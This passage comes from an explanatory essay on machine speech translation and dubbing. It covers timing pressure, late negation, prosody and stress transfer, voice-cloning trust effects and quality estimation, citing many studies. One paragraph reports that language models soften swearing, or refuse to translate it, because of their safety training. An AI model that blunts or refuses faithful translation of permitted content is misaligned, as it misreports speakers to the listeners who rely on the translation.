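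It therefore matters how much weight a system gives to meaning. In *X-Dubbing*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one method that produced eight candidate translations and chose among them by a combined score, which weighted lip synchronisation four times as heavily as translation quality. When the candidates were paraphrases, the score for words shared with a reference translation fell from 41.93 to 26.81. Some of this large fall may reflect different wording rather than wrong meaning.

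Their own system learned from pairs of candidate translations in which the preferred one was at least as good on every measure, including an automatic estimate of translation quality. This stops the model from learning to sacrifice meaning for better timing, as long as the quality estimate falls when meaning is lost. In tests on French talks dubbed into English, 97.1% of clips had speech within 20% of the original duration, compared with 75.3% for the best rival system, and the word-overlap score was 42.34. Fifteen people rated the timing and naturalness of 12 clips, but nobody rated whether the dubbed versions preserved the speakers' claims.

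Cui and colleagues at the Chinese video company Bilibili tested general-purpose language models on 1,000 short segments of Chinese video. Without a length limit, the English translations typically ran 32% longer than the available time. Asking the models to be brief reduced the overrun to 13%, but human ratings of accuracy fell from about 4.95 out of 5 to about 4.4. The researchers' own model, trained with a reward for staying within a syllable limit, overran by only 2% and scored 4.85 or 4.91, depending on the version.

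Those ratings are good, but the automatic checks could easily miss a lost hedge. One of them translates the English back into Chinese and looks for the nouns, names and numbers of the original, and "I think" contains none of these. In one version of the training, a back-translation with a similarity score of 0.8 earned as much reward as a perfect match. When the researchers let the model shorten as far as it could, it cut about half the original's syllables, partly by removing inessential modifiers, which may include hedges like "perhaps".

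### What human dubbers give up

Professional dubbers face the same conflict, and *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) examines how they resolve it. The researchers collected 319.57 hours of television from Amazon Studios and based most of their analysis on 42,850 pairs of matched lines from 11 shows with English originals and Spanish and German dubs.

Dubbers gave up lip sync more often than any other constraint. Even when the actor's mouth was visible, the dubbed speech required the same mouth shape as the original only about 12.4% of the time. That figure is probably a little low, since small errors in locating each sound would reduce it.

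Timing was looser than many engineers had assumed. In the median line, the original and dubbing actors spoke simultaneously for 73% of the time that either was speaking. Most dubbed lines also missed the 10% target for length in characters. Dubbers' speaking rate varied less than the original actors' did, and when a translation had more words, they tended to let it run longer instead of rushing.

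Brannon and colleagues concluded that dubbers don't sacrifice meaning either, because two automatic quality scores were about the same for lines spoken on and off screen. This is their weakest finding. If timing pressure harms translation, the harm should be greater on screen, but dubbers matched the original timing only slightly better there (an average overlap of 68.4%, against 66.2%), so the comparison was unlikely to detect it. The researchers also had no access to the translations before they were adapted for dubbing, and an automatic score may not reflect a dropped "perhaps". Karakanta and colleagues had earlier found lower quality on screen in a different collection.

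The findings on timing still suggest that having the doctor pause after the sentence would be an easy improvement. The Spanish voice could continue into the pause, so the translation wouldn't have to be rushed or false.

### Waiting or guessing

A live system needs a policy, a rule for deciding at each moment whether to keep listening or speak. The best-known simple policy is wait-k, from *STACL* (2018). The system waits for k words, then produces one word for each new word it receives. With k set to 2, it produces its third word after hearing four.

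*STACL* uses the example of a Chinese sentence about President Bush meeting Putin in Moscow, with the verb at the end. The wait-2 system produced "met" after receiving only the words for "Bush", "president", "in" and "Moscow". It guessed correctly, but the sentence could also have ended with Bush speaking or arriving in Moscow. Koshkin, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment*, point out that a short wait (small k) forces the system to invent verbs that come late, while a long wait (large k) makes the delay unacceptable.

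Adaptive policies wait longer when a sentence requires it. Koshkin and colleagues trained a model that can output a "wait" symbol instead of a word. In the training data, each translated word appears only after the speaker has finished the word it corresponds to. The model is more likely to output "wait" when its prediction of the next word is uncertain. When translating a long English description into Japanese, it paused for nearly two seconds and then produced the Japanese in a burst. *Do LLMs Need Architectural Changes for Simultaneous Speech Translation?* (2026) describes another method, which drafts a translation of everything heard so far but holds back the last few words, which later speech is most likely to change.

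Late negation is riskier than a late verb. A German doctor might say "Ich empfehle dieses Medikament meinen Patienten nicht" ("I do not recommend this drug to my patients"). The "nicht" (not) comes last, about two seconds after "empfehle" (recommend) at an average speaking rate, but English needs the "not" before "recommend". A system that stays less than two seconds behind the speaker has to guess whether the doctor recommends the drug, and "I recommend this drug to my patients" is the more likely sentence.

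Hedges that come late in the original sentence are easier to keep. In Japanese, "kamo shiremasen" ("might") comes at the end of the sentence, after the verb. A system that has already said "This drug works for some patients" can add "perhaps", and the English still sounds natural.

Time pressure also favours leaving things out. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* (2026) explicitly lets its system drop fillers and summarise repeated material. Human interpreters compress too. In an example from *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), a long sentence about climate change becomes "Rising global temps and sea level challenge coasts." The short version keeps the topic but loses "alarming" and "unprecedented", which showed how serious the speaker thought the problem was. If a system drops "I think" as a filler, the speaker will sound more certain.

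### What a delay figure measures

Researchers measure delay in several ways. *SimulU* (2026) reports how much speech the system hears before its first output, and *DIAL-S2ST* (2026) reports both the average delay and how late the translation finishes. Xue, Ouyang and Li (2026), in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation*, calculate the average by comparing each translated word with an ideal time:

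ideal time of word i = start of source sentence + (i − 1) × (length of source sentence ÷ number of words)

The word count comes from the system's translation or a reference translation, whichever has more words. The delay is the average gap between each word's ideal time and when the system finishes it.

The German sentence lasts about 2.7 seconds and its correct translation has nine words, so the ideal times are 0.3 seconds apart. Suppose two systems each speak one word every 0.3 seconds, in the middle of a longer talk. One waits for "nicht" and finishes its first word at 3.0 seconds, so its delay is 3.0 seconds. The other starts after "empfehle", finishes its first word at 1.0 seconds, and says "I recommend this drug to my patients". Its delay is only 1.0 seconds, but it reverses the doctor's advice. A delay figure is therefore of little use without a measure of errors.

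### Errors and delay in recent tests

*LLMs Can Achieve High-quality Simultaneous Machine Translation as Efficiently as Offline* (2025) plots delay against the share of translated words that correspond to nothing in the source. In English-German and English-Chinese tests, an adaptive policy had a lower share than wait-k at every delay. This supports waiting selectively, although the measure includes harmless additions and excludes omissions, such as an untranslated "not".

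IWSLT, an annual speech-translation competition, set delay limits of two and four seconds for its 2026 live systems, according to *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2026). Koshkin and colleagues note that among the systems using large models, quality did not always rise in proportion to delay.

Xue and colleagues tested speech-to-speech systems on five English talks of about ten minutes each. ByteDance's Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 averaged a delay of 7.9 seconds and a quality score of 85.39 when translating into German. Its average delay rose to 9.4 seconds for Japanese, but its quality score was only 45.48. The researchers traced much of the problem to garbled Japanese speech, which a longer delay wouldn't fix.

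They also found that live systems have a version of the dubbing problem. Japanese speech usually lasted longer than the English it translated, by up to about three seconds a sentence, and the extra time accumulated. Near the end of a talk, the Japanese could be more than 200 seconds behind. By then the speaker may be on another slide, and a listener's question may be about something said three minutes earlier. Chinese speech was usually shorter than the English, and one of the two systems kept up in that language. The average delay understates the backlog because it leaves out translated words spoken after the talk ends.

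*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026), the most direct recent comparison with people, did not score delay. It compared five commercial systems with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. On a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, the best system ranked among the stronger humans for meaning. On an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, no system came close to the stronger humans. Humans were more likely to leave things out selectively while keeping the speaker's line of thought, and even the best machines were more likely to distort it. Ding used the final text on each system's screen, so errors that a system displayed and then replaced did not count, although a listener would have heard them.

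### Correcting a mistake aloud

Live captions can change after they appear. A system can translate the whole sentence again whenever new words arrive, replacing "I recommend" with "I do not recommend" when the speaker says "nicht". The text flickers, and a fast reader may already have read the wrong version, but the correct one stays on the screen. *Opportunistic Decoding with Timely Correction for Simultaneous Translation* (2020) introduced a measure of how often a system revises its text and a measure of delay that counts a word only once it is final.

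This method fails for speech because "we cannot 'rewrite' audio" (*Navigating the Minefield of MT Beam Search in Cascaded Streaming Speech Translation*, 2024). If the system has already said "I recommend this drug to my patients", it can only add more words, such as "Correction: the doctor does not recommend it". That takes about two seconds, during which the doctor keeps talking and the system falls further behind.

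The correction, like an announcement of doubt, needs to be in a voice that listeners won't mistake for the doctor's. In a clone of the doctor's voice, "Sorry, I do not recommend it" would sound as if the doctor had misspoken.

Human interpreters routinely correct themselves. *Bridging the Usability Gap* (2026) finds that current machine systems have no principled way of managing errors and no mechanism for deciding when to ask for clarification or flag a mishearing. None of the 2025 and 2026 evaluations above measures whether a system corrects a spoken mistake. Some scoring methods could discourage such corrections. Xue and colleagues give the lowest possible quality score to any translated sentence that matches nothing in the source, which could include a spoken correction. A system that reversed the doctor's advice and then corrected the error might score worse than one that left it uncorrected.

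## Tone, emphasis and emotion

A translation can get every word right and still misreport the speaker, because how people speak also conveys meaning. Saying "Qué buena idea" ("What a good idea") in a weary voice instead of a warm one turns it from praise into an insult, but an ordinary transcript leaves out the prosody that makes the difference.

### What the voice adds to the words

Intonation can determine whether a speaker is making a claim or asking a question. In Spanish, "Funciona en niños" means "It works in children", and "¿Funciona en niños?" means "Does it work in children?" The words and their order are the same, so a listener relies on intonation to tell them apart. If a doctor asks the question with a rising voice and the speech recogniser ends it with a full stop, the English dub will have the doctor claim that it works in children.

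Stressing a word draws attention to it and usually implies a contrast with something else the speaker might have said. The English version of the doctor's sentence, "I think this might help some patients", means different things depending on which word is stressed.

| Stressed word | What a listener is likely to infer |
|---|---|
| **I** | Other doctors may disagree |
| **think** | The doctor isn't certain |
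| **this** | Some other treatment is less promising |
| **might** | Nobody should count on it |
| **help** | It won't cure them |
| **some** | Other patients won't benefit |

A dub that stresses the wrong word can imply a claim the speaker did not make, even if it adds no words. Software that looks for added words will not detect this.

Languages also differ in whether they convey emphasis through voice or wording. Spanish speakers usually leave out "yo" ("I"), so a doctor who says "Yo no lo recetaría" is often hinting that other doctors would prescribe the drug. The English translation, "I wouldn't prescribe it", keeps that hint only if "I" is stressed. The Spanish transcript includes "yo", but a translation component that outputs plain English text doesn't mark "I" for the synthesiser to stress.

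People convey doubt and anger more through their whole delivery than through single words. When a doctor slows down and stretches a vowel before naming a dose, a nurse who hears it knows to check the dose. If a dub gives the dose briskly, it removes a hedge that the doctor expressed only through delivery.

### Three ways to carry tone across

The simplest cascade discards the speaker's prosody, and the synthesiser generates its own. Modern synthesisers match the delivery to the text, so "I'm so sorry" may sound sorry whether or not the speaker did. Avila and Ward (2023), in *Towards cross-language prosody transfer for dialog*, listened to the synthetic English and Spanish that differed most from what bilingual speakers had produced. The synthetic speech often failed to lengthen vowels or vary its speed where the speaker was thinking or unsure, and it generally sounded read or rehearsed.

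A second method keeps the text but adds notes for a controllable synthesiser to follow. The system marks stressed words, inserts labels such as "laughter", or writes an instruction such as "speak angrily". A third method uses an end-to-end model, which can learn expression directly from sound, without first putting it into words.

YouTube's Expressive Speech mixes these methods by adding tone to a transcript-based dub. It is available to all channels in eight languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), and YouTube says it aims to capture "a creator's original emotion and energy". The announcement does not include a measure of how often the dubs preserve that emotion.

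Cheng, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *STEB*, compared six research and commercial speech translation systems on 32.6 hours of Chinese and English speech, much of it drama. Software described the emotion in the source and translated speech, and a language model scored the match from 1 to 5, with separate scores for laughter, crying and breathing. The results below are for Chinese into English. Word overlap compares the translation with a reference version, and voice similarity measures how much the new voice resembles the original speaker's.

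| System | Design | Word overlap | Emotion (1–5) | Laughter etc. (1–5) | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage cascade | Text with notes | 38.2 | 1.73 | 2.25 | 0.497 |
| Two-stage cascade | Text with notes | 41.6 | 1.68 | 2.31 | 0.498 |
| UniSS | End-to-end | 28.6 | 3.61 | 1.31 | 0.411 |
| SeamlessExpressive | End-to-end | 17.8 | 3.10 | 1.29 | 0.302 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | End-to-end | 26.0 | 3.34 | 1.25 | 0.416 |
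| Step-Audio 2 | End-to-end | 30.8 | 3.57 | 1.58 | 0.475 |

The cascades scored higher on words but much lower on emotion. Their lead on words may be overstated, because a model from Alibaba's Qwen family generated the reference translations and both cascades translate with Qwen models, which may phrase things similarly. The emotion scores are also approximate. They correlated at about 0.52 with human ratings, though people's ratings correlated with one another at only 0.58.

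Written instructions about emotion hardly helped. The three-stage cascade scored 1.73 both with and without them. "Angry" is a crude description of a voice, and a synthesiser may not follow even that. Instructions worked better for laughter, a distinct event that a label can place between two words, but no system did well. Losing a laugh can be serious, since listeners often rely on one after "I could kill him" to know that the speaker is joking.

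### ContraProST and the first broad test of prosody

Prosody can also change which words a translator should choose. *Speech is More Than Words* (Tsiamas, Sperber and colleagues, 2024) presents a test of this called ContraProST, which includes the English sentence "John laughed at the party". With a pause after "laughed", it means John was at the party when he laughed, and the German translation is "John lachte während der Party". With a pause after "at", it means he ridiculed the party, and the translation is "John lachte über die Party".

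GPT-4 wrote most of the material, including two readings of each sentence and a translation of each reading. A synthetic voice then spoke both readings. After filtering, about 1,300 to 1,400 examples remained for each target language (German, Spanish and Japanese). They covered stress, pauses, whether a sentence was a statement or a question, emotion, and polite or impolite tone.

The hardest version of the test had a system translate both recordings. Let A and B be the correct translations of the two recordings, and let a and b be what the system produced for them. If s(X, y) is an automatic score for how good y is when X is the correct translation, the system passes only if

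s(A, a) > s(B, a) and s(B, b) > s(A, b)

A system that ignores the voice produces the same German for both recordings, so a and b are identical and the two conditions cannot both hold. The test needs pairs because such a system could pass by luck with only one recording.

Averaged over the three languages, the four end-to-end models in the main comparison solved 7.6% to 14.8% of the examples, and the three cascades solved 2.5% to 8.9%. One Meta model, run both ways, solved 13.1% end-to-end and 8.9% as a cascade. Because the model was the same, the gap is good evidence that the transcript itself loses information.

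The exception was questions, which systems handled fairly consistently, while stress was the hardest category. Cascades could handle questions too, because a recogniser that detects rising pitch can write a question mark. The cascade that did worst used a recogniser that writes no punctuation.

These systems are now old, and the examples were designed so that prosody would matter, so the results cannot show how often a wrong stress or pause changes the meaning of an ordinary talk. They do show that a system can score well on general translation quality and still handle prosody badly. The cascade of Whisper and a separate translation model had the highest average translation quality but passed only 5.2% of the prosody test.

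### Getting the stress onto the right word

ContraProST examined translated text, while later work has examined whether a listener can hear the stress in translated speech. *STRESSTRANSFER* (Chen, Song and Nakamura, October 2025) described a system that translates English speech into Chinese text, with tags around the words to stress, then passes the text to a controllable synthesiser. If an English speaker says "I didn't say *he* stole the money", the tag should fall on the Chinese word for "he". The researchers also assembled a benchmark of 218 English recordings with Chinese translations that people had checked for stress.

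Four experts who listened to the Chinese speech judged that the new system had kept the emphasis in 46.0% of cases, compared with 45.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a synthesiser and 41.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio. The gap between the new system and Gemini amounts to about two of the 218 recordings, too few to be a real lead.

When a language model judged Gemini's tagged text, the stress was in the right place 68.4% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the synthesised speech. Although the two judging methods differ, the gap suggests that the synthesiser failed to make many correct tags audible.

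The same group next worked on the synthesiser in *Evaluating and Preserving Lexical Stress in English-to-Chinese Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Two native Mandarin speakers recorded 418 sentences with weak, medium and strong stress on a marked syllable. The researchers retrained the synthesiser on these recordings, which total under three hours. Their automatic measure counts a success only when the Chinese stress falls on a character that corresponds to the stressed English word.

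| System | Stressed words carried over (automatic) | Success according to listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained synthesiser | 60.8% | 78% |
| Earlier tagging system, ordinary synthesiser | 24.6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 25.7% | 12% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 25.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary synthesiser | 15.7% | 17% |

The improvement is large, and it came from a small amount of suitable data. However, the listening test used only 20 sentences and six bilingual listeners. The earlier tagging system scored 46.0% in the first study but 17% in this one, which used different listeners, a stricter instruction about stress position and a newer version of the synthesiser. Percentages from separate stress tests are therefore hard to compare. The retrained system speaks in one default voice, so the study does not show that a clone of the speaker's voice could place stress just as well.

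Even at 78% accuracy, the emphasis is wrong in about one stressed sentence in five. If a doctor says that the tablets are safe for *adults*, a parent needs to hear that stress because it implies that they may not be safe for children.

### Why copying the melody can mislead

A system that tries to avoid these problems by copying the original's rise and fall in pitch can change the meaning of the translation. In Mandarin, pitch is part of the word. "Mǎi", with a low or dipping tone, means "buy", and "mài", with a falling tone, means "sell". An English speaker who insists that clients should *buy* will often say the word with a sharp fall. A system that imposed this fall on the Chinese syllable would make "buy" sound more like "sell".

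Mandarin speakers can stress a syllable without changing its tone, for example by lengthening it and exaggerating the tone it already has. Song and colleagues therefore had their speakers keep each syllable's tone intact. They found that a stress detector built on an English design caught only 18% of Mandarin stress, while a redesigned detector that worked syllable by syllable caught 89%. Someone checking a Mandarin dub with an English-style detector could therefore conclude that it had lost its emphasis when listeners could hear it plainly.

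Copying intonation can also mislead listeners when the languages are closer. Avila and Ward recorded bilingual people in unscripted conversation and then had them re-enact selected remarks in their other language, which produced 1,871 matched English and Spanish pairs. English remarks often ended on a rising pitch where the Spanish ones didn't. English speakers can use this rise to check that the listener is following, but these speakers rarely did so in Spanish. If a system copies the rise, a confident English statement may sound like a question in Spanish.

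The researchers tested three ways of predicting how the human re-enactment would sound, using 227 held-out pairs. For English into Spanish, speech synthesised from text alone had an average error of 12.65 on their scale. Copying the English prosody reduced the error to 11.35, and predicting the Spanish prosody from the English with a simple formula learned from other pairs reduced it to 9.23.

*PACT* (Song and Nakamura, 2026) builds a speech translation system on this idea. The system represents a Spanish remark as 101 numbers. Comparing these numbers for two utterances tracks how similar listeners find their intent. From them, the system predicts the 103 numbers that a matching English remark would have, and uses these to steer a synthesiser that imitates the speaker's voice. On 30 pairs of remarks, its output scored 79.3 out of 100 for similarity to the human version when translating into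 English, and 82.9 into Spanish. The best rival systems scored 73.8 and 81.4. The comparison probably favours PACT, because the similarity measure comes from the same line of research as the numbers that steer the system. Thirty pairs are also too few to show whether the 1.5-point lead in Spanish is real.

A fair standard for machines also depends on how well human dubbers do. In August 2026, Xie, Ulgen and colleagues examined professionally dubbed television in *Is Prosody Lost in Translation?*, using about 16,000 pairs of clips for each of English–German, English–Spanish and English–French. Software matched the words in each pair, put them in the same order, and compared their pitch and loudness. A correlation of 1 would mean that the pitch or loudness of the two clips rose and fell together throughout.

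The average correlation was 0.23 to 0.25 for pitch and 0.17 to 0.18 for loudness. Shuffling the dubbed contours reduced it to about 0.01 for pitch and no more than 0.04 for loudness, so the resemblance is real but weak. Clip length matched much more closely, at 0.88 to 0.89. Nouns accounted for more of the shared pattern than verbs or small words such as "the".

An actor can express the same anger with a different melody, and errors in automatic word matching lower the correlation, so the figures do not show that dubbing actors lose three-quarters of the emotion. Some of the gap may still be real loss, but comparing pitch and loudness cannot separate that loss from these other causes. Because professional dubs do not closely copy the original contour, a close copy cannot be treated as the mark of a good dub. All three language pairs are European, and none includes a tonal language, for which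 the match could be even weaker.

### Politeness, swearing and insults

Word choice also affects tone. An English-speaking doctor who says "You have to stop smoking" uses the same "you" for a child and a judge. Spanish requires a choice between the familiar "Tienes que dejar de fumar" and the formal "Tiene que dejar de fumar". The familiar form can sound disrespectful to an elderly stranger, who will blame the doctor. A translation system has to infer the relationship from the rest of the recording, and in a video for the general public there may be no single right answer.

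Translation from Spanish into English loses the distinction between the formal "usted" and the informal "tú", because English has only "you". If a Spanish politician switches from "usted" to "tú" when addressing an opponent in the middle of a debate, the audience may hear contempt. The translation could add an insult to compensate, but the politician would then appear to have said something quotable and much cruder. A colder tone of voice is a better substitute, if the system can produce one.

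Translations of swearing can understate the speaker's anger. If a worker says of a pay offer, "Es una mierda" ("It's shit"), then "The offer is disappointing" keeps the verdict but makes the worker sound formal and calm. Language models can soften swearing in this way because their developers train them to avoid offensive output, and in extreme cases a model refuses to translate at all. In a dispute, softening weakens a warning that the other side needs to hear. Unlike softening, bleeping a word at least shows the audience that something is missing.

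A system can also make a polite person sound offensive, as when it translates a friendly "cabrón" as an obscenity or when speech recognition mistakes "beach" for "bitch". An invented insult misinforms the listener, as a softened one does, but the speaker may also lose a friendship or a job over it.

Voice and wording have to agree as well. If a translation component tones the worker's sentence down and the synthesiser then copies the worker's fury, listeners hear someone shouting that an offer is disappointing. They may take this for sarcasm, or think the speaker unstable. A test that scores the words and the voice separately could pass both despite the mismatch.

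### Does a convincing voice make an error more convincing?

The first argument for expressive cloned voices is that a neutral voice can misrepresent the speaker. If a mother pleading for news of a missing child sounds calm, viewers miss part of what she said and may judge her for it. Cloning also makes conversations easier to follow. In *Same Voice, Different Language*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 45 native or fluent Chinese speakers watch a simulated meeting with different soundtracks. On a nine-point scale of mental effort, cloned voices averaged about 2.4, compared with 3.1 and 3.3 for two kinds of generic synthetic voice. Participants valued being able to tell who was speaking.

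The clones also scored higher on social impression, which covered how credible and likeable the speakers seemed. The synthetic versions used the same words, so the voice alone raised this rating. A cloned voice would presumably raise it for a wrong translation too, though the experiment did not include one.

Cloning can make speakers sound more authoritative than they do in their own recordings. *Voice “Cloning” is Style Transfer* (Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 86 non-native English speakers reading a passage aloud, and clones of their voices made by three commercial or open-source models. A group of 177 American listeners rated the originals and clones without knowing which were which. They rated the clones as warmer (2.8 against 2.4 on a five-point scale) and more authoritative, and were more willing to trust instructions or answers from them.

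The clones also sounded more like native speakers, so some of the added trust may reflect listeners' attitudes to foreign accents. The experiment involved no translation, but a dub usually removes the speaker's accent too. If the effect carries over to dubbing, a dub could make a hesitant doctor sound more confident both by changing "might" to "will" and by using a cloned voice.

Other evidence points the opposite way. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated character the cloned voice of an online creator whom the participants knew. In the main study, with 65 people, the familiar voice did not bring participants' trust in the character significantly closer to their trust in the creator. Many found the character stiff or artificial, and some noticed where the clone differed from the real voice.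 This is reassuring about cloned voices on their own, but it is weaker evidence about dubs, where the viewer sees the actual creator speaking and has good reason to connect the voice with that person.

No published experiment appears to have tested which errors people believe when they hear correct and deliberately wrong translations in cloned and generic voices. The nearest evidence about undetected loss comes from text. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 306 people a source beside either a smooth translation or one revised to keep more of the original. For simple stories, people rated the more faithful version higher. For difficult literary and philosophical prose, their ratings showed no reliable difference. These readers had the source in front of them, whereas a listener to a dub has no source to look at and less time to think.

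When people do notice errors, they may think less of the speaker. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports that mistakes in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' opinions of both the speaker and the content. A good voice clone may make this worse, because viewers who don't realize software is involved can't blame it for the errors.

The worst combination is a voice that sounds very like the speaker but doesn't convey their feelings, and it is already common. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the two cascaded systems produced the voices most like the original speakers and had the lowest emotion scores. Listeners can discount the calm of a stock voice, but if they hear a mother's own voice sounding composed, they will probably conclude that she was composed. Until a system can reproduce emotion about as well as it copies a voice, a clearly different narrator is the more honest choice for a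 plea, a quarrel or testimony. For a cooking lesson or a software tutorial, where little depends on the speaker's feelings, a clone is easier to listen to and may well be worth the risk.

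## Estimating which passages are unreliable

A system has to find a doubtful passage before it can correct it or warn a listener about it. Quality estimation has to do this using only the source, the rendering, and the numbers that the recognition and translation models computed while producing it. The result can trigger a flag, which signals that a particular passage may be wrong.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Main failure |
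|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Numbers the translation model computes as it writes | A probability for each word or part of a word | Good wording scores low when other wordings would also do |
| Sampled translations | The source, translated several times with some randomness | A measure of how much the versions differ | An error that appears in every version goes unnoticed |
| Trained quality estimation | The source and one translation | A score for the sentence, or marks on doubtful words | Accuracy falls on subjects and languages that are rare in the training data |
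| Language-model judge | The source, one translation and written instructions | A score, a list of errors, or both | Many marks are wrong, and results vary greatly between models |

### One weak word in a confident sentence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so getting these probabilities takes no extra computation. Suppose the dub of the doctor's sentence is "This will help some patients", and the model gave "will" a probability of 0.3 and each of the other four words 0.9.

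Multiplying the five numbers gives the probability of the whole sentence, about 0.20. This product shrinks with every added token. A sentence of 20 tokens, all at 0.9, would score only 0.12, although it has no weak word. Engineers often correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which for five tokens is the fifth root of the product:

(0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.72

Five tokens at 0.72 each would have the same geometric mean, so the mean doesn't show that nearly all the doubt concerns one verb. The problem gets worse in longer sentences. If 19 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.3, the mean is 0.85. The lowest probability in the sentence is more useful than the mean for finding doubtful passages, because it identifies "will" as the uncertain word.

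A high probability does not guarantee that a translated word is faithful to the speaker either, because it measures how expected the word is given the text that the model received. If the recogniser has turned "podría" (might) into "podrá" (will be able to), then "will" is a reasonable translation of the transcript, and the translation model may well give it a probability of 0.9.

### When low probability means several good answers

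A good translation can get a low probability when other translations are equally good. Dinh and Niehues (2026) illustrate this in *Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* with the German sentence "Ich werde anfangen", which can become "I will begin" or "I will start". The probabilities of all the tokens at one position have to add up to 1, so two equally good verbs can have at most 0.5 each.

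Training has the same effect. Each training example treats one word choice as correct and every other as wrong. If the data contain both English versions, a model does best by splitting the probability between "begin" and "start", because giving "begin" a probability near 1 would incur a large penalty on the example with "start".

When several synonyms are plausible, each gets a lower probability, so even a good translation can have a low overall probability. Dinh and Niehues found a translated instruction beginning "Switch to the next program step" that people had scored 0.97 out of 1, although the product of its token probabilities rounded to 0.00. "Switch" had a probability of only 0.05 because "proceed", "continue", "move", "go" and "advance" were also plausible. "Disgusting, persistent odor" had a perfect human score but a product of 0.07.

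The doctor's hedge can also get a low probability when it is correct. In "This might help some patients", the model may assign about 0.3 each to "might", "could" and "may", the same probability that "will" had in the wrong version. A system that flagged every word at 0.3 would warn listeners about a choice between synonyms.

Dinh and Niehues' remedy is an extra output layer, the Sigmoid Head, which scores each token independently, so "begin" and "start" can both score close to 1. But ordinary training would still count "start" as wrong whenever the example contained "begin". Dinh and Niehues therefore trained the layer to separate the word in each example from ten others, leaving out of those ten any word that the original model already rated highly.

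The new scores had an average correlation of 0.325 with human ratings of biomedical translations in seven language pairs, compared with 0.098 for ordinary probabilities. They also beat COMETKiwi (0.197), a widely used estimator trained on human ratings. COMETKiwi did better on more general texts, which resembled its training data, with a correlation of 0.377 compared with 0.217 for the new scores.

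The remedy could work poorly for hedges. A word can be a strong candidate because it is a synonym or because it is a common mistake, and the method treats the two cases alike. If the original model gives "might" a probability of 0.5 and "will" 0.4, both count as strong candidates, so the new layer never learns from this example that "will" is wrong.

### Translating the same sentence ten times

A system can also translate a sentence repeatedly and see whether the versions agree. Suppose ten attempts at the doctor's sentence use "might" four times, "could" three times and "may" three times. For another sentence, six versions have "might" and four have "will". Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out such results are:

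H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of versions that use each word. The first set has an entropy of 1.57 bits and the second 0.97, so the harmless variation looks worse than the dangerous one. If software first groups words with the same meaning, the first figure falls to zero and the second stays at 0.97. But the software has to judge correctly which words express equal certainty, and people often disagree about that.

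When Dinh and Niehues sampled ten translations per sentence from each of two models, entropy correlated with translation quality at only about 0.09 and 0.11. The Sigmoid Head reached 0.47 and 0.61 on the same material, without needing ten translations per sentence. In both cases, software scored translation quality using correct translations as a reference.

Running a model repeatedly on the same input and comparing the outputs works best when errors change between runs. Koenecke and colleagues could find sentences that Whisper had invented by transcribing each recording twice, because the inventions tended to change. Comparison doesn't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If a translation model always replaces "its" with "North Korea's", ten translations will all name a country that the speaker didn't mention, and their agreement will give no sign of the mistake.

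### Learning from human ratings

Trained estimators learn from translations that people have rated. COMETKiwi converts the source and the translation into lists of numbers, compares them, and predicts the rating a person would give. Other estimators mark the words that seem wrong. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian"), mistranslated as "I don't speak Spanish!" The first kind of estimator gives the translation 25%, and the second marks "I" and "Spanish".

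*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Google researchers built. One predicts scores, and the other marks errors and how serious they are. The second also copies some of the surrounding text, so that if "patients" occurs twice, its output shows which one is in doubt. A dubbing system needs this detail because a score of 80 for a sentence does not show whether the doubt concerns the word "might" or a misplaced comma, which listeners won't hear.

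Overall ratings also give little weight to small errors, even serious ones. Vasileva and Sim's quality model, for example, missed most of the small additions.

An estimator can become less reliable at flagging errors if developers also use it to produce the translations. Many train their translation models to score well on COMET, the family of metrics that includes COMETKiwi, or use it to pick the best of several candidates. If COMET overrates a fluent error, the system is more likely to pick that error, and COMET will overrate it again when used to flag doubtful passages. Lavie and colleagues found that several COMET-based tools agreed better with human judgments when the comparison excluded translation systems that developers had probably tuned this way. A dubbing company should therefore use one estimator to choose translations and a different one to flag doubtful passages.

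### Language models as judges

A general language model can act as a judge without further training. It receives the source, the translation and instructions, and it can explain its verdict, for instance by noting that the Spanish expresses only a possibility. The quality of the verdicts depends heavily on the model. Dinh and Niehues had two models judge their own translations. The verdicts of Tower, a model specialised for translation, had a correlation of 0.29 with translation quality, compared with 0.09 for OLMo, a small general model.

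Locating errors is harder still. Lavie and colleagues tested tools on 16 language pairs by comparing the characters each tool marked as errors with those a person had marked. One team instructed OpenAI's reasoning models to mark only high-confidence errors. Even so, only about 10% of the text they marked matched the person's marks, and they found 20% of the text the person had marked. GemSpanEval marked less text, and its figures were 28% and 11%. It had the best average F1 score, a measure that combines the two figures and is high only when both are, but that score was just 13%. On the 14 pairs that had a second human annotator, that annotator scored 47%.

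That human figure reflects how much people disagree about where an error begins and ends. For English-to-Japanese translation, the second annotator scored only 12%, compared with 10% for the best tool. A different averaging method raised the best tool's score to 30%, but it also raised the second annotator's to 72%. The tools all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

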